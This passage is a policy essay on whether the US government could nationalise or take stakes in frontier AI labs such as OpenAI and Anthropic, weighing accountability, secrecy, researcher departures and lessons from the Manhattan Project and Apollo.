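In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a tax that companies would pay in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs.

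A minority stake would give the public a share of the profits but would not let the government decide what a lab trains. Some legislators were wary even of stakes. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate defence panel wanted to limit the Pentagon's direct investments, create an oversight board and require regular briefings. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the government shares in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

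The main argument for full public ownership is accountability. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, noting that people have called for central control in every major technological revolution. That history is a reason to be cautious about such calls, but it does not show that central control would be wrong for a technology that can find flaws in the world's encryption.

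Public ownership makes a project accountable only if someone outside it can see what it does. A national frontier project would probably be secret, with a few congressional committees overseeing it. Harris and Harris want the country to prepare for such a project but worry that it would concentrate power as never before. They propose safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. But a president may never have to decide on a nuclear launch, while a model might carry out millions of tasks a day, too many for a chain of command to approve individually.

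Other countries might also respond with their own projects. Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun, citing Chinese plans to invest about $250 billion, adjusted for local prices, in infrastructure. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues for talks on dangerous capabilities and crisis communication before security officials in both countries decide that only state control is safe. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue. A secret American project would make such talks harder, because China would have to guess how far the project had got.

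By early December 2026, the US government had not nationalised any frontier lab. It had gained influence in smaller steps, such as testing models before release and asking labs to stop some codebreaking research. The Cairo Review calls this "soft nationalisation". It is cheaper than a takeover and requires few new laws, so it seems more likely unless there is a war or a serious AI accident.

### Whether the researchers would stay

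A takeover could also destroy what the government wanted to control. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines the government putting increasing pressure on Anthropic. It first obtains an existing model, which falls behind within a few months. It then forces the company to retrain a model. Three or four important researchers, who are rich enough to quit, leave, and their colleagues lose time reorganising. Investors become nervous about political risk, so the government has to guarantee the company's computing contracts, and it demands board seats and classified work in return. Security clearances divide the staff, customers leave for faster competitors, and the government ends up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

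The scenario is invented, and it assumes that the staff are hostile and have other labs to go to. If the government took over every American lab at once, researchers who wanted to stay in the field would have to move abroad. A visible threat might also make them more willing to stay. Many leading physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. AI agents may also make labs less dependent on a few people. But jhallard gives a good example in Meta, which offered researchers from other labs enormous pay packages and still did not regain a place among the leaders. If Meta could not assemble a leading team with money, the government is unlikely to do better by legally ordering people to stay when they would rather leave.

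Secrecy would slow the work even if everyone stayed. The Manhattan Project's military head, Leslie Groves, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion because the scientists could not solve the problems otherwise. A national AI project could copy that arrangement at one site, but doing so would be difficult with thousands of people at several companies' data centres.

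### Whose achievement it would be

Suppose the government did all this, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, working on company chips, trained the best model in the world for the project. This would show that the state could pay, persuade or compel the people who can build a frontier model, but not that the NSA could build one itself.

The Manhattan Project worked in much the same way. The Army directed it, the University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the reactors that made plutonium. But the government kept the laboratory after the war, along with many of its staff, and Los Alamos still designs nuclear weapons. A government can therefore retain expertise that it first borrowed, but it can also lose it. Contractors did most of the work on Apollo, and after the programme ended the United States went decades without a rocket that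 could send people to the Moon.

If the companies took back their staff and chips right after a crash project, the agency almost certainly could not train the next model. To be able to, the government would have to keep a team of researchers at salaries close to those at the labs, replace their chips every few years and let them train large models continually.
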